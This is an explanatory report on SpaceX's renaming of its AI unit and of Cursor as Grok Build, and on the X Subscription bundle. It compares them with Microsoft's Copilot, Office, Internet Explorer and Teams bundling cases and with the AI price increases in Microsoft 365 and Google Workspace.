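Ehsan thinks the Grok name could put off Cursor's developers, and it is one of several names that SpaceX has moved around. In the second half of 2026, its AI unit changed its name twice, renamed its subscriptions and dropped the name of its best-known coding tool.

| Date | Old name | New name | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Twitter | X | The social network |
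| 6 July 2026 | xAI | SpaceXAI | The AI unit |
| October 2026 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXSI | The AI unit |
| 12 October 2026 | X Premium, SuperGrok and Cursor's own plans | The X Subscription | The plan for new customers |
| 30 November 2026 | Cursor | Grok Build | The coding tool |
| 7 December 2026 | @Cursor | @Build | What teams type to call the tool from Slack, GitHub and similar services |

Musk revealed the name SpaceXAI in May, two months before the unit adopted it, according to Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). The name lasted about three months. On 4 October, a user on X asked Musk about renaming the unit SpaceXSI, and he replied, "Yes, we will make that change" (Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk Says He Will Rename SpaceXAI To SpaceXSI* (2026), a Reuters report). In September, President Donald Trump had told the UN General Assembly that American government documents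 would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The new name therefore followed a political cue and had little to do with the products.

Cursor's staff had more warning. In August, just before the sale closed, The Information reported that managers had told them the Cursor name would probably disappear from new products. For example, a general-purpose agent code-named Sand might be sold as Grok Bot. One person said Cursor had no immediate plans to rename its existing tools, but SpaceX renamed the main one 108 days after the purchase.

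### Two coding tools called Grok Build

SpaceX already had a product named Grok Build, a coding agent that runs in a terminal (the text window where programmers type commands). xAI's *Introducing Grok Build* had announced an early test version for SuperGrok and X Premium+ subscribers. In July, Axios listed Grok Build and Cursor as separate places to use Grok 4.5.

Grok Build is now the name of both the desktop app formerly called Cursor and the older terminal tool that accompanies it. The terminal tool has kept its interface but now runs on Cursor's agent harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps.

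This makes older information hard to interpret. A review of Grok Build from September is about the terminal tool, while one from December may be about the editor. In July, users discovered that running the terminal tool in a folder could upload everything in that folder to xAI's cloud storage (Willison, 2026, *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*). One user said it had uploaded login keys, a password database, and family photos and videos. xAI disabled the feature and published the tool's code, and Musk promised to delete the uploaded data. The incident did not involve Cursor, but anyone who looks up Cursor's new name may come across it.

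### The current Grok products

凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026) lists five products under the Grok name.

| Product | What it does |
|---|---|
| Grok | Answers questions in chat or by voice, and makes images and video |
| Grok Build | Writes and changes software, in a desktop app or a terminal |
| Grok Bot | Carries out office work in the user's other software |
| Grok API | Lets developers use Grok models in their own software |
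| Grok Origin | Stores code for AI agents to work on |

Grok is also the name of the models that power these products, which makes the name Grok Build confusing. When the tool was still called Cursor, a programmer could talk about using Claude in Cursor, and it was obvious which was the model and which was the tool. This is less obvious when the programmer talks about using Claude in Grok Build. The choice of model affects the bill, because the usage pool covers Grok models and Claude costs extra.

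### Old words at new prices

The names of the tiers also come mostly from older plans, and only one of them has kept its price.

| Word | Older plan | Tier of The X Subscription |
|---|---|---|
| Plus | X Premium+, $40 | Plus, $8 |
| Premium | X Premium, $8 | Premium, $30 |
| Super | SuperGrok, $30 | Super, $100 |
| Ultra | Cursor Ultra, $200 | Ultra, $200 |

"Plus" used to mark the most expensive plan on X and now marks the cheapest paid tier. SuperGrok's closest replacement is Premium, not Super. Existing customers can keep their old plans, so both sets of names are in use at once. A customer with the old Premium pays $8 for social features, while one with the new Premium pays $30 for those features, Grok Bot and a coding tool.

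In its launch announcement, SpaceXSI uses "Premium" in two senses. It first describes the plan as combining Grok, Grok Bot, Cursor and X Premium, meaning the social network's paid features. Further down, Premium is the name of the $30 tier. A Plus subscriber therefore gets much of what X Premium used to offer without being on the Premium tier.

Buying the wrong tier would be the most expensive mistake. Someone who wants a checkmark and remembers that it came with Premium could choose the $30 tier when the $8 one would do, and spend an extra $264 a year. But the price is on the sales page, so most people would probably notice. Existing X Premium subscribers are more likely to be misled about what they already have, for example if they read that Premium includes Grok Bot.

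Because nothing in the name "The X Subscription" refers to AI or coding, a programmer could easily mistake the plan for a subscription to the social network. SpaceXSI sells it on the AI unit's website, whose address still uses the name xAI. But the plan's name is familiar to people who already pay for X.

### The company's case for one brand

SpaceXSI dropped the Cursor name to bring its coding products together under a single brand, according to its announcement, *Cursor Is Now Grok Build* (Faisal, 2026). The change has some engineering basis, since the two tools now share a harness. Keeping two names for such closely related products would also have required an explanation.

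Much of the announcement was about what would stay the same. Ehsan reports that SpaceXSI promised "the core app experience is unchanged", including the code editor, saved agent sessions and third-party models. The Cursor logo also remains.

The company's post on X also described Grok Build as rewritten from scratch and three to ten times faster. 凤凰网 reports more narrowly that the main change was a rewrite of the Agents Window, where programmers direct their agents. The window responds three times faster and can handle dozens or even hundreds of agents at once. A small team used Grok Build's own agents to finish the work in weeks instead of the months the company had expected.

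These improvements may make customers more willing to put up with the change, but they are not a reason for it, because SpaceX could have released the same software under the Cursor name.

### What people have said about the names

Little commentary has been published, and it is mostly jokes and passing remarks. On 4 October, Chu (2026) called the move to SpaceXSI "another identity change" for the unit in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*. A day later, Frank (2026) joked in *Why SpaceXAI Is Rebranding As SpaceXSI* that the name "rolls off the tongue like Lake Amerigo Vespucci".

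On 30 November, Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, mocked the coding tool's new name in the headline but noted that the tool keeps the harness that made it popular. On 1 December, Faisal remarked that SpaceX had bought one of the world's most popular AI code editors and retired its name less than four months later. Ehsan made the most serious criticism, about lock-in, the same day.

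Journalists have not always used the name SpaceXAI for the same thing. In July, Engadget described it as the new name of the company formed by merging SpaceX and xAI, but noted that SpaceX still had its own account on X. In October, Deccan Chronicle used it for the AI unit alone.

None of this shows that customers have bought the wrong plan or mistaken one Grok product for another. It is also early to judge Grok Build, because the new name was less than a week old at the start of December and teams had not yet had to switch from @Cursor to @Build.

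### Recognition against neutrality

A shared name should help most with people who know Grok but have never heard of Cursor. There are probably many of them, since Grok has a much larger audience. If SpaceXSI sells a coding tool to people on X as Grok Build, they can tell from the name who makes it and roughly what it is for.

The new name is mainly a problem for the customers Cursor already had. They did not need help recognising the product, and many had chosen it because it worked with any company's models, but the new name suggests a tool for using Grok. In practice, users of the terminal tool have more models to choose from since the change. AlternativeTo reports that it now supports models from Anthropic and Google and several open-weight models. SpaceXSI now has to explain this to new customers, who are unlikely to guess it from the name.

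A coding tool can succeed under a model's name. Claude Code is named after Anthropic's models, and it overtook Cursor. But Claude Code's customers generally wanted Claude, and Grok has been less popular with developers. If Grok improves, its name could become an advantage among programmers too.

The shared brand also means that public opinion of Grok and X can affect how companies see the coding tool. Before the acquisition, a company's software buyers might have had no opinion of Cursor's owner. Now that the tool is called Grok Build, a privacy scandal involving the chatbot would raise questions about the tool too, even if the two handled data quite differently. Some companies may have these doubts because SpaceX owns the tool, whatever its name, so it would be hard to tell how much harm the rename alone did.

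### The Copilot review

Microsoft's use of one name, Copilot, for several AI products is better documented. *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) is a decision by the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's self-regulatory body, which opened the case as part of its routine monitoring and closed it on 30 May 2025.

Microsoft used the name Copilot for AI features in Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and Teams, and for Business Chat, a chatbot that could draw on a company's internal files and the web. Copilot in Word could create a Word document, but Business Chat could only write text, which the user had to copy into Word. Microsoft nevertheless described Copilot on its website as "working seamlessly across all your data".

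The division found that consumers "would not necessarily understand the differences". It attributed this to the use of one name for everything and the context of the claims. Microsoft submitted customer feedback that showed no confusion between Business Chat and Copilot in the Office apps, but the division called it limited, and it did not change the result.

Microsoft also argued that its buyers were mostly IT and business managers, who could question a sales representative during a process that typically lasted about nine months. The division replied that a later conversation cannot correct a misleading advertisement. The website was open to everyone, including business customers without technical knowledge.

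The division judged what the advertising conveyed and did not measure how many customers were confused. It relies on its own expertise when it has no reliable evidence of how consumers understand a claim. Better data might have helped Microsoft, as usage records did on another point in the same case. Microsoft's claims about summarising and rewriting files left out limits on file size, but the division accepted that these limits did not affect how consumers used Copilot, because the records showed that people rarely ran into them.

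It recommended that Microsoft clearly disclose any important limits on what Business Chat could do. It did not recommend a new name, although Fast Company's *How Microsoft turned ‘copilot’ into a catchall for AI* described the decision as a request to adjust both Copilot's branding and its advertising. Microsoft disagreed with the conclusions about its phrasing and implied claims, but agreed to follow the recommendations. It told Fast Company that it was "happy to make small adjustments" to explain the differences between the chat and the in-app versions.

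Even people who studied Microsoft's Copilot products closely gave different accounts of them. The National Advertising Division said Microsoft had renamed Business Chat as Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Fast Company treated them as separate products and traced Copilot Chat to an older service called Bing Chat Enterprise.

Grok's product names are easier to tell apart, since "Build" and "Bot" at least suggest different uses. The usage pool is the closest parallel to Business Chat, because an advertisement that promised "Grok usage" without qualification could lead people to expect free use of every model in Grok Build. SpaceXSI's launch announcement disclosed that third-party models cost extra, but it described them as available "in Cursor". Customers who first encounter the tool as Grok Build need the same warning under the new name.

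## Microsoft's bundles: Office, Internet Explorer and Teams

Microsoft sold bundles decades before it used the name Copilot. Its Office suite replaced the leading word processor and spreadsheet of the early 1990s. Microsoft later added the Internet Explorer browser to Windows and the Teams meeting and chat app to Office, and both additions led to competition cases. The three bundles differ from The X Subscription in how much market power the seller already had, how much each extra user cost the seller, and how often the same people wanted all the products.

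### How Office overtook WordPerfect and Lotus

In 1991, companies usually bought their word processor and spreadsheet separately. WordPerfect had about 48% of word processor revenue, and Lotus, which made the 1-2-3 spreadsheet, had about 66% of spreadsheet revenue. Microsoft had 23% of word processor revenue and 19% of spreadsheet revenue, according to *Ain't it "suite"?* (Gandal, Markovich and Riordan, 2018).

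Both leaders had built their businesses on DOS, the text-based operating system that Windows was replacing. Microsoft was first with a Windows spreadsheet and a Windows suite, while its competitors struggled to make stable Windows versions of their programs.

Microsoft also changed how companies bought software by selling its programs as a package. Future of Capitalism's *How Excel Beat Lotus 1-2-3 and VisiCalc* (2014) quotes an account from the news site Re/code that programs priced at $300 or $500 each cost $700 together. Three bought separately would have cost between $900 and $1,500. Microsoft sold the package to senior managers, who cared less than daily users about which spreadsheet was best. Hardcore Software's *032. Winning With the Suite*, an insider's history, describes the package as a big bet in 1994, when Microsoft's own staff still thought in terms of separate programs.

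The change was fast. The table gives the licences for Windows programs that the three companies sold.

| Year | Word processors | Spreadsheets | Suites | Suites as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 4.7 million | 3.4 million | 0.6 million | 7% |
| 1994 | 6.0 million | 5.0 million | 7.7 million | 41% |
| 1996 | 3.2 million | 3.1 million | 26.8 million | 81% |
| 1998 | 2.4 million | 2.0 million | 38.8 million | 90% |

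Lotus and WordPerfect both had their own suites by 1993, but reviewers preferred Microsoft's. Novell bought WordPerfect in 1994 and sold it to Corel two years later. IBM bought Lotus in 1995. The Corel and Lotus suites won some customers in 1996, and Microsoft cut its prices in response. By the end of 1998, Microsoft dominated the market.

### How much of this was due to the suite?

Sales figures alone can't separate the effect of the suite from the effects of Windows and of better programs. Gandal and colleagues therefore built a statistical model in which a customer can buy one program, a suite, two programs from different companies, or nothing. They fitted it to prices, sales and review scores from 1992 to 1998, then simulated the 1995 market with and without Microsoft's suite.

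They estimated a correlation of 0.46 between how much a customer valued word processors and how much they valued spreadsheets, where 0 would mean the two were unrelated and 1 that they rose and fell together perfectly. Customers also valued a suite at about $23 more than its two main programs combined, because it included extra software and its parts worked together.

In the simulation, WordPerfect sells only a word processor and Lotus sells only a spreadsheet. The amounts are averages per potential customer, including those who buy nothing.

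| | Microsoft sells only separate programs | Microsoft also sells a suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's profit | $2.90 | $5.20 | +79% |
| WordPerfect's profit | $0.80 | $0.52 | −35% |
| Lotus's profit | $0.60 | $0.38 | −37% |
| Customers' gain (value minus price) | $4.50 | $6.10 | +36% |

In the simulation, the suite reduces each rival's profit by about a third but leaves customers better off. It costs $246, compared with $233 for Word and Excel together before Microsoft introduces it, but the value it adds for customers exceeds the $13 difference.

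In this study, bundling raises Microsoft's profit by 79% when customers who value one program highly also tend to value the other, and by only 48% when their tastes are opposed. Bundling is usually said to work best in the second case. The difference comes from the cost of supplying the software and from the many people who buy neither program.

Suppose each program costs $100 to supply. One customer values the word processor at $150 and the spreadsheet at $110, and another values them the other way round. Selling the programs separately at $150 each earns a profit of $100. Each customer would pay $260 for both, so a suite at that price earns $120. But if each customer values the less useful program at $20, the pair is worth $170 to each of them but costs $200 to supply, so a suite can't be sold at a profit.

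The study's estimates are imprecise because it has only 62 data points. Neither the effect of price nor the two figures behind the correlation are statistically significant, so the sales data don't establish whether the correlation is positive or negative. A 2001 survey of about 160,000 Americans supports a positive correlation, since people who used a word processor were also more likely to use a spreadsheet. The finding that customers gained is more reliable, because it held in nearly all of the simulations the economists ran with different plausible estimates.

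However, the simulation assumes that Lotus and WordPerfect stay in business. It doesn't measure what customers lost later from having one dominant supplier.

### The case for better products

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis read every software review they could find from a 15-year period. They concluded that Microsoft won when its products were better and lost when they were not, according to a summary on the website of their publisher, the Independent Institute. Microsoft won in word processors, spreadsheets and browsers, and lost in financial software, online services and handheld computers.

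Their best evidence comes from Apple's Macintosh, where Microsoft did not control the operating system. Another article from the Independent Institute reports that Excel had 90% of the Macintosh spreadsheet market in 1989 but only 10% of the PC market. Word had 51% of the word processor market on the Macintosh and 15% on the PC. Between 1986 and 1996, 83% of reviews comparing Macintosh spreadsheets rated Excel the best or joint best. Microsoft could evidently win without Windows and before it relied on suites.

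But quality doesn't explain the timing well, because PC reviewers were already praising Excel in the late 1980s, years before most customers left Lotus. The move to Windows made those customers choose again, and the suite gave them a reason to buy both programs from the same company.

The two explanations also partly overlap. Gandal and colleagues used Liebowitz and Margolis's review scores to account for quality, and still found that customers valued the suite itself. In reviews from 2001, Microsoft and Lotus had equal average scores on everything except how well the programs worked together, where Microsoft scored 8 and Lotus 5. This is a difference in quality that exists only because the programs form a suite.

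Like Microsoft's applications in 1991, SpaceXSI's AI models are not the market leaders. But Microsoft owned Windows, and its competitors had to rewrite their programs to run on it, whereas Claude and ChatGPT don't need X to work.

The cost of supplying Office hardly depended on how much the customer used it, unlike the cost of running an AI agent. Gandal and colleagues estimated that a copy cost Microsoft about $226 to supply in 1995, including packaging, manuals and telephone support. That is far more than the near-zero cost economists often assume for software.

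Office also had a more natural set of customers. Many people who write reports also make spreadsheets, and they benefit when a table from one program works in the other. Nobody has published a comparable correlation for X and Cursor, and programmers gain less from using the two together. The closest equivalent in the X plan may be Grok's access to posts on X, which helps with questions about the news but rarely with writing code.

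### Internet Explorer and the threat to Windows

In 1998 the American government sued Microsoft, accusing it of using Internet Explorer to protect Windows from competition. The case did not concern the Office suite.

*United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001), a decision by the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, explains why a browser could threaten an operating system. Windows had more than 95% of the market for operating systems on Intel-compatible PCs, and would have had more than 80% if Apple's system were included. More than 70,000 programs ran on it. People chose Windows because it had the most programs, and developers wrote for it because it had the most users, so even a better operating system would have struggled to attract users or developers.

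Netscape's Navigator, then the leading browser, offered a way around this. It ran on several operating systems and supplied some of the basic functions that developers usually took from Windows. If developers came to rely on Navigator instead, their programs would run on any computer that had it, and customers could choose an operating system based on price and quality. Navigator was years away from supporting major programs, but Microsoft had a reason to stop it before then and could afford to give Internet Explorer away for that purpose.

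Microsoft stood to gain from tying by keeping the monopoly it already had. This answers the argument that a monopolist gains nothing by tying because it could charge more for its main product instead.

The bundle hurt Netscape mainly by limiting its access to customers. The two cheapest ways to distribute a browser were to have a PC maker install it or an internet provider include it with its software. Microsoft licensed Windows and Internet Explorer together at one price and barred PC makers from removing the browser's icon. PC makers could add Netscape's Navigator, but having two browsers confused beginners, and their support calls were expensive to handle. Microsoft also gave internet providers a place on the Windows desktop if they promoted its browser. In return, AOL, the largest provider, agreed to supply other browsers to no more than 15% of its subscribers.

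Liebowitz and Margolis include browsers among the markets that Microsoft won on quality. The D.C. Circuit objected to restrictions that would have held back a competitor however good its browser was, so it did not need to decide which browser was better.

### What the appeals court decided

The court treated maintaining a monopoly and tying as separate offences, and reached different conclusions about them.

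The appeals court largely upheld the trial judge's finding that Microsoft had broken the law on monopolies. For each action, the government first had to show harm to competition, and therefore to consumers, rather than just to a competitor. Microsoft could then offer a justification, and the government had to rebut it or show that the harm outweighed it. Under this test, the court found nearly all of Microsoft's restrictions on PC makers illegal. It also ruled against two design decisions. Microsoft had left Internet Explorer out of the Windows tool for removing programs, and had mixed the browser's code with the operating system's so that deleting the browser would damage Windows.

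Microsoft won on some points. The court allowed it to give the browser away and to stop PC makers from automatically replacing the whole Windows desktop with another one. The court also excused Microsoft for making Windows sometimes override a user's choice of browser, because the company gave technical reasons that the government had not rebutted.

For the tying claim, the trial judge had applied a rule that makes some ties illegal regardless of their harms and benefits. The appeals court thought this rule too blunt for software on which other programs run. Under the rule, two products count as separate if customers want to buy them separately. That test relies on past demand, and customers may have bought two things separately only because nobody had yet found a good way to combine them. The court gave the example of word processors, which had absorbed spelling checkers.

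The appeals court therefore overturned the tying verdict and told the trial court to weigh the combination's benefits against its harm if the government still wanted to pursue the claim. It also rejected the claim that Microsoft had tried to monopolize the browser market, and threw out an order to split the company into separate operating systems and applications businesses. The case later ended in a settlement.

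X has far less control over AI than Windows had over PC software. A person can use X and Claude Code on the same computer without interference. SpaceXSI can give Grok a prominent place on X, much as Microsoft put its browser on the desktop, but OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses without needing X to reach customers.

SpaceXSI also cannot copy Microsoft's pricing, because its own costs rise with use. Once Microsoft had written its browser, each additional user cost it very little, so it could offer unlimited use for free and even pay internet providers for each customer they signed up.

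Almost everyone who bought a PC in the late 1990s had a use for a browser, although many companies wanted the same browser on all their computers, including those that didn't run Windows. A much smaller share of X's users have a use for a coding agent.

### Teams and the price of leaving it out

Microsoft included Teams by default in Office 365 and Microsoft 365, its office subscriptions for businesses. Slack, which makes a competing workplace messaging app, complained to the European Commission in 2020, and Salesforce later bought Slack. The Commission opened a formal investigation in July 2023 and issued its objections in June 2024, after alfaview, a German video-meeting company, had also complained.

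In *Commission accepts commitments offered by Microsoft to address competition concerns*, the European Commission describes its preliminary view that Microsoft dominated the worldwide market for online productivity software for businesses and had illegally tied Teams to its own software since at least April 2019. The Commission thought this gave Teams an advantage in reaching customers, and that competing apps worked less smoothly with Outlook and Word. It also worried that the bundle strengthened Office against companies that sold individual programs, which recalls the argument about Navigator and Windows.

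Microsoft began selling some suites without Teams in 2023 and 2024, but the Commission thought the changes were too small. In May 2025 it asked competitors and customers to comment on a new offer from Microsoft. Microsoft then widened the price difference between some suites with and without Teams by 50%, and the Commission accepted the offer on 12 September 2025. Slack and alfaview withdrew their complaints. According to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Teams Settlement Offer Ends EU Abuse Probe* (2025), competitors and customers had raised no serious objections.

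Microsoft lists the smallest difference it may leave between the price of a suite with Teams and the same suite without it.

| Suite | Minimum difference per user per month |
|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 E3 and E5, Office 365 E3 and E5 | €8.00 |
| Microsoft 365 Business Standard and Premium, Office 365 E1 | €3.00 |
| Microsoft 365 Business Basic | €1.50 |

Microsoft chose to apply these price differences worldwide from 1 November 2025. It also added a €1 difference to a suite for frontline workers, which the agreement did not require. Teams on its own must cost at least €8 or €3, depending on the version. Without that rule, Microsoft could sell the cheaper suite and then add Teams for almost nothing.

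The price difference matters because even a better product struggles to compete with one that comes free with something else. Suppose a company thinks Slack is worth €3 more per employee per month than Teams. If leaving out Teams saves the company nothing, Slack must charge less than €3 to win its business. If leaving it out saves €8, Slack can charge up to €11. For a company with 1,000 employees, the €8 saving comes to €96,000 a year.

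The pricing terms last seven years, while the terms on letting other software work with Microsoft's and on moving data out of Teams last ten. The Commission made no final finding that Microsoft had broken the law, but it can fine the company up to 10% of its annual turnover for breaking its promises.

There is little evidence yet on whether the price differences have helped competitors. To judge that, we would need to know how many companies have chosen suites without Teams, and how many of those then bought Slack or a similar product. Even a large move to the cheaper suites would not show that competitors had gained, because some companies may only have stopped paying for an app they did not use.

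The dispute has since moved to Britain, where Slack and Salesforce sued Microsoft over the bundling of Teams at the High Court in London on 23 April 2026, Tobin (2026) reported for Reuters. Microsoft said the case lacked merit, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Microsoft faces UK antitrust lawsuit from Slack over Teams bundling* (2026). It blamed Slack's slow growth on "inferior capabilities", according to Windows Central's *Microsoft blames Slack's lackluster growth on "inferior capabilities"*. Salesforce had said after the Commission's decision that the bundle caused "many years of lost competition", Newsday reported. The two sides are again arguing over bundling and quality, but there is no study like the one on Office to help settle the question.

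Teams had an easier route to customers than Cursor has through X. A company that already pays for Word and Outlook for all its staff can give everyone Teams at once, while the X Subscription reaches X's users one at a time. Colleagues who share documents also usually need to talk to each other. Each Teams user costs Microsoft something, since calls and files pass through data centres, but people can attend only so many meetings in a day, whereas an agent has no such limit on its use.

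Microsoft's bundling of Teams with Office is more like Cursor's treatment of Grok than like the bundling of Cursor with X. Within Cursor, the fee covers Grok but not Claude, just as the price of Office covered Teams but not Slack. Regulators took up the Teams case because of Microsoft's position in office software, and Cursor has no comparable position in coding tools.

### Why market power comes first

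A tie can harm competition only if customers find it hard to refuse. If a café sold coffee only with a sandwich, people who wanted just coffee would go next door, and the café would have to stop or offer a better deal. But if it were the only café in an airport, some would buy the sandwich and then not buy one from another shop. American tying law therefore requires market power in the first product, and the European rule that the Commission applied to Teams covers only dominant companies.

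Power in the first market also helps courts tell harmful bundles from useful ones. The D.C. Circuit reasoned that companies without market power will bundle two products only when the savings outweigh customers' loss of choice. Otherwise a competitor would sell the products separately and take their customers. The cost of an extra user and the overlap in customers mainly affect whether the bundle makes money.

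The court listed four things a plaintiff must prove under the stricter American rule on tying. Some of them might be true of the X Subscription.

| What the plaintiff must prove | Windows and Internet Explorer | The X Subscription |
|---|---|---|
| The products are separate | Disputed, because Microsoft had integrated them | Probably, since SpaceXSI used to sell them separately |
| The seller has market power in the first product | Yes, with more than 95% of the market | Doubtful |
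| Customers have no choice but to take the second product | PC makers had to license both | New subscribers have to take the whole plan |
| The tie shuts competitors out of a substantial amount of trade | Disputed | No evidence so far |

X's market power depends partly on which other products count as part of its market. Courts ask which products customers could reasonably use instead, and whether they would switch if the price rose well above the competitive level. X has some power over people who have built an audience there, since they can't take their followers with them. It would have much less market power if the market included every social network where people read news or follow friends.

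X's position with advertisers is weaker. The fall in its advertising revenue suggests many of them can do without X. SpaceXSI also has no monopoly in AI that X could help protect.

The free version of X makes a tie even weaker. Someone who rejects the paid plan can keep reading, posting and reaching followers, and loses only extras such as the checkmark and creator tools. Someone who wants those extras can buy the cheap Plus tier and still subscribe to a competitor's AI. PC makers that rejected Microsoft's terms, by contrast, risked losing Windows altogether.

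SpaceX's data centres give it power over its AI competitors that the X Subscription does not, because Anthropic and Google rent computing capacity there. If SpaceX threatened to withdraw that capacity to help Grok, the effect would depend on how quickly the two companies could find chips elsewhere.

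## AI added to office subscriptions: Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace

In January 2025, Microsoft and Google each added an AI assistant to their existing office subscriptions and raised the price. These are the closest precedents for The X Subscription because each company used an established subscription to give AI to customers who hadn't asked for it.

### Copilot and the Classic plan

Microsoft 365 Personal and Family are the home versions of Office. Microsoft added Copilot to them in Australia on 31 October 2024 and in the rest of the world in January 2025. Existing subscribers paid nothing extra until their next renewal, when Microsoft moved them to a more expensive plan unless they opted out, according to *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (Stanciuc, 2026).

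| Annual plan | Without Copilot | With Copilot | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal, Australia | A$109 | A$159 | 46% |
| Family, Australia | A$139 | A$179 | 29% |
| Personal, UK | £59.99 | £84.99 | 42% |

Subscribers could avoid the increase by moving to a "Classic" plan, which kept the old features at the old price. Microsoft offered it only to existing customers and for a limited time, BTW Media reports.

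Many subscribers may never have known about the Classic plan. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Microsoft in October 2025 over how it told about 2.7 million customers of the change. According to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians over Microsoft 365*, the company sent subscribers two emails and published a blog post, none of which mentioned Classic. Customers found out about it only if they selected "Cancel subscription" and continued to the next page. The regulator learned of this partly from customer complaints and forums such as Reddit.

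The ACCC alleges that Microsoft deliberately hid the plan to keep more people on the expensive one. It wants penalties and compensation for customers. The maximum penalty for each breach is A$50 million or three times the benefit Microsoft gained from it, whichever is greater. If the court can't determine the benefit, it can use 30% of Microsoft's adjusted turnover during the breach instead.

If all 2.7 million customers paid the increase for one year, Microsoft took in an extra A$108 million to A$135 million. Three times that is A$324 million to A$405 million. The benefit from any breach would be smaller than the extra revenue, because some customers would have accepted Copilot even if they had known about Classic.

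After the ACCC sued, Microsoft told Australian customers they could switch to Classic and get a refund, iTnews reported in *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle*. Microsoft is still fighting the case. By July 2026 it had filed its defence, but the court had not ruled. In *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026), the law firm Maddocks expects a dispute over when a seller's silence amounts to misleading a customer.

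Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened its own investigation of the same renewals on 29 July 2026. The CMA's *Microsoft consumer protection enforcement case* states that the CMA has made no finding, and BTW Media reports that initial evidence gathering runs through December.

Both regulators are concerned with what Microsoft told its customers. Neither objects to a company adding AI to a subscription or charging more for it. Microsoft would probably have stayed out of court in Australia if it had emailed customers all three choices (pay more, switch to Classic or cancel), though more customers would then have chosen Classic.

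### What home subscribers were paying for

Home subscribers did not leave in large numbers. Microsoft (2026) told investors that between April and June 2026, consumer revenue from Microsoft 365 was 24% higher than a year earlier and subscriptions were 7% higher. Revenue per subscription therefore rose by about 16%. Consumer revenue growth slowed to 17% in the next quarter because, according to the *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), the price increase was starting to drop out of the year-on-year comparison.

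These figures show that people will pay more for a subscription that includes Word, Excel and online storage, but they are little evidence of whether anyone wanted Copilot. A household with years of documents in Word might have paid the extra A$50 even if Microsoft had added nothing. The ACCC made a similar point when it described the Office apps as essential to many people, with few substitutes.

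The refund offer in Australia would be a better test. Customers who received it could choose between the same software with Copilot for A$159 a year and without it for A$109. The share who kept the more expensive plan would show how many valued Copilot at A$50 a year or more, though it would also include people who ignored the email.

### Gemini in Workspace

Google Workspace is a business subscription that includes Gmail, Docs and Google's other office tools. Until January 2025, companies that wanted the Gemini assistant in these tools bought it as an add-on. The business version cost $20 per user per month. Google then included Gemini in the standard business plans and raised their prices. The Business Standard plan, for example, went from $12 to $14 per user per month on an annual contract.

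The bill for each user fell from $32 to $14 for companies that already paid for the add-on, and rose by $2 for companies that had not wanted Gemini.

For every 100 users on Business Standard, Google now collects $1,400 a month. It previously collected $1,200 plus $20 for each user with the Gemini add-on, so the change raised Google's revenue if fewer than ten of the 100 had it. That seems likely, given how few business customers were paying for Microsoft's equivalent a year later. But Google also took on the computing costs of everyone who started using Gemini because it was included.

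The change also removed a useful measure of demand. When Gemini was an add-on, each purchase showed that a company thought it was worth the price. Gemini now comes with the subscription companies use for email, so a renewal doesn't show whether they would pay for Gemini separately.

### Copilot seats at work

Microsoft kept Copilot separate for most businesses, at a list price of $30 per user per month on top of a Microsoft 365 plan. Paid seats are therefore a better measure of demand than home subscriptions.

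| Date (2026) | Paid Copilot seats | Total paid business seats | Share with Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 15 million | 450 million | 3.3% |
| April | 20 million | – | – |
| July | Over 30 million | – | – |
| October | No new figure | 470 million | About 6%, using July's Copilot figure |

The January figures come from *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats* (Foley, 2026). Foley notes that they exclude home subscribers and people who use only Copilot Chat. The 470 million figure comes from *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026) and may be an estimate.

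Paid seats doubled in six months, which is fast growth for a product at this price, but about 94% of business seats still don't have it.

The list price overstates what companies are willing to pay. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an advisory firm, reported in April that many customers were getting 20% to 40% off, lowering the price to $18 to $24. Some companies also get Copilot as part of E7, a new package that also includes security products and software for managing agents. E7 had sold millions of seats by October. A company may buy E7 mainly for the security products, just as a household may buy Microsoft 365 for Word.

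At the full list price, 30 million Copilot seats would bring in $10.8 billion a year. Discounts of 20% to 40% on every seat would reduce that to between $6.5 billion and $8.6 billion. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft 365 Exceeds 450 Million Commercial Paid Seats* estimated that the mid-2026 price increases on ordinary business plans would bring in roughly another $10 billion, about as much as those Copilot seats would at full price. Spread over 450 million seats, that is less than $2 per seat per month, close to what Google added for Gemini.

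### Did people use it?

Having Copilot, trying it and relying on it are different things, and Microsoft's disclosures mix them together.

In July, Microsoft said that new business customers were reaching "high usage" within days of getting Copilot, compared with months a year earlier. It defines high usage as more than 80% of a customer's users being active in a given month. Someone who asks Copilot to summarise one email in a month would presumably count as active, so the figure measures how many people try it.

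Microsoft also said that conversations per user had nearly doubled in a year, and that average weekly engagement matched that of Outlook and Teams. These are better signs of regular use, but Microsoft didn't explain how it compares engagement with a chatbot to engagement with an email program, which many people leave open all day.

The October figures showed that daily users of Copilot had risen by nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year, but Microsoft gave no new totals, as Millward (2026) pointed out in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*. Paid seats had grown by half in the previous quarter, so much of the increase in daily users could have come from new customers getting started. Microsoft had also just merged its home and work versions of Copilot into one product, and it isn't clear whether the daily figure includes both.

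Some large customers have bought Copilot for most or all of their staff. England's National Health Service is giving it to 505,000 people after a trial in which, Microsoft said, it saved each employee an average of 43 minutes a day. Over 20 working days that is more than 14 hours, which at almost any wage is worth far more than $30. If most employers expected savings near that size, far more than 6% of seats would have Copilot by now. They may doubt that their own staff would save as much time, or that they would use it for productive work.

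All these usage figures come from Microsoft, which is trying to sell the product. They are reasonable evidence that use is growing among people whose employers chose to pay for Copilot, but much weaker evidence about people who received AI automatically, as Microsoft's home subscribers and Google's Workspace customers did.

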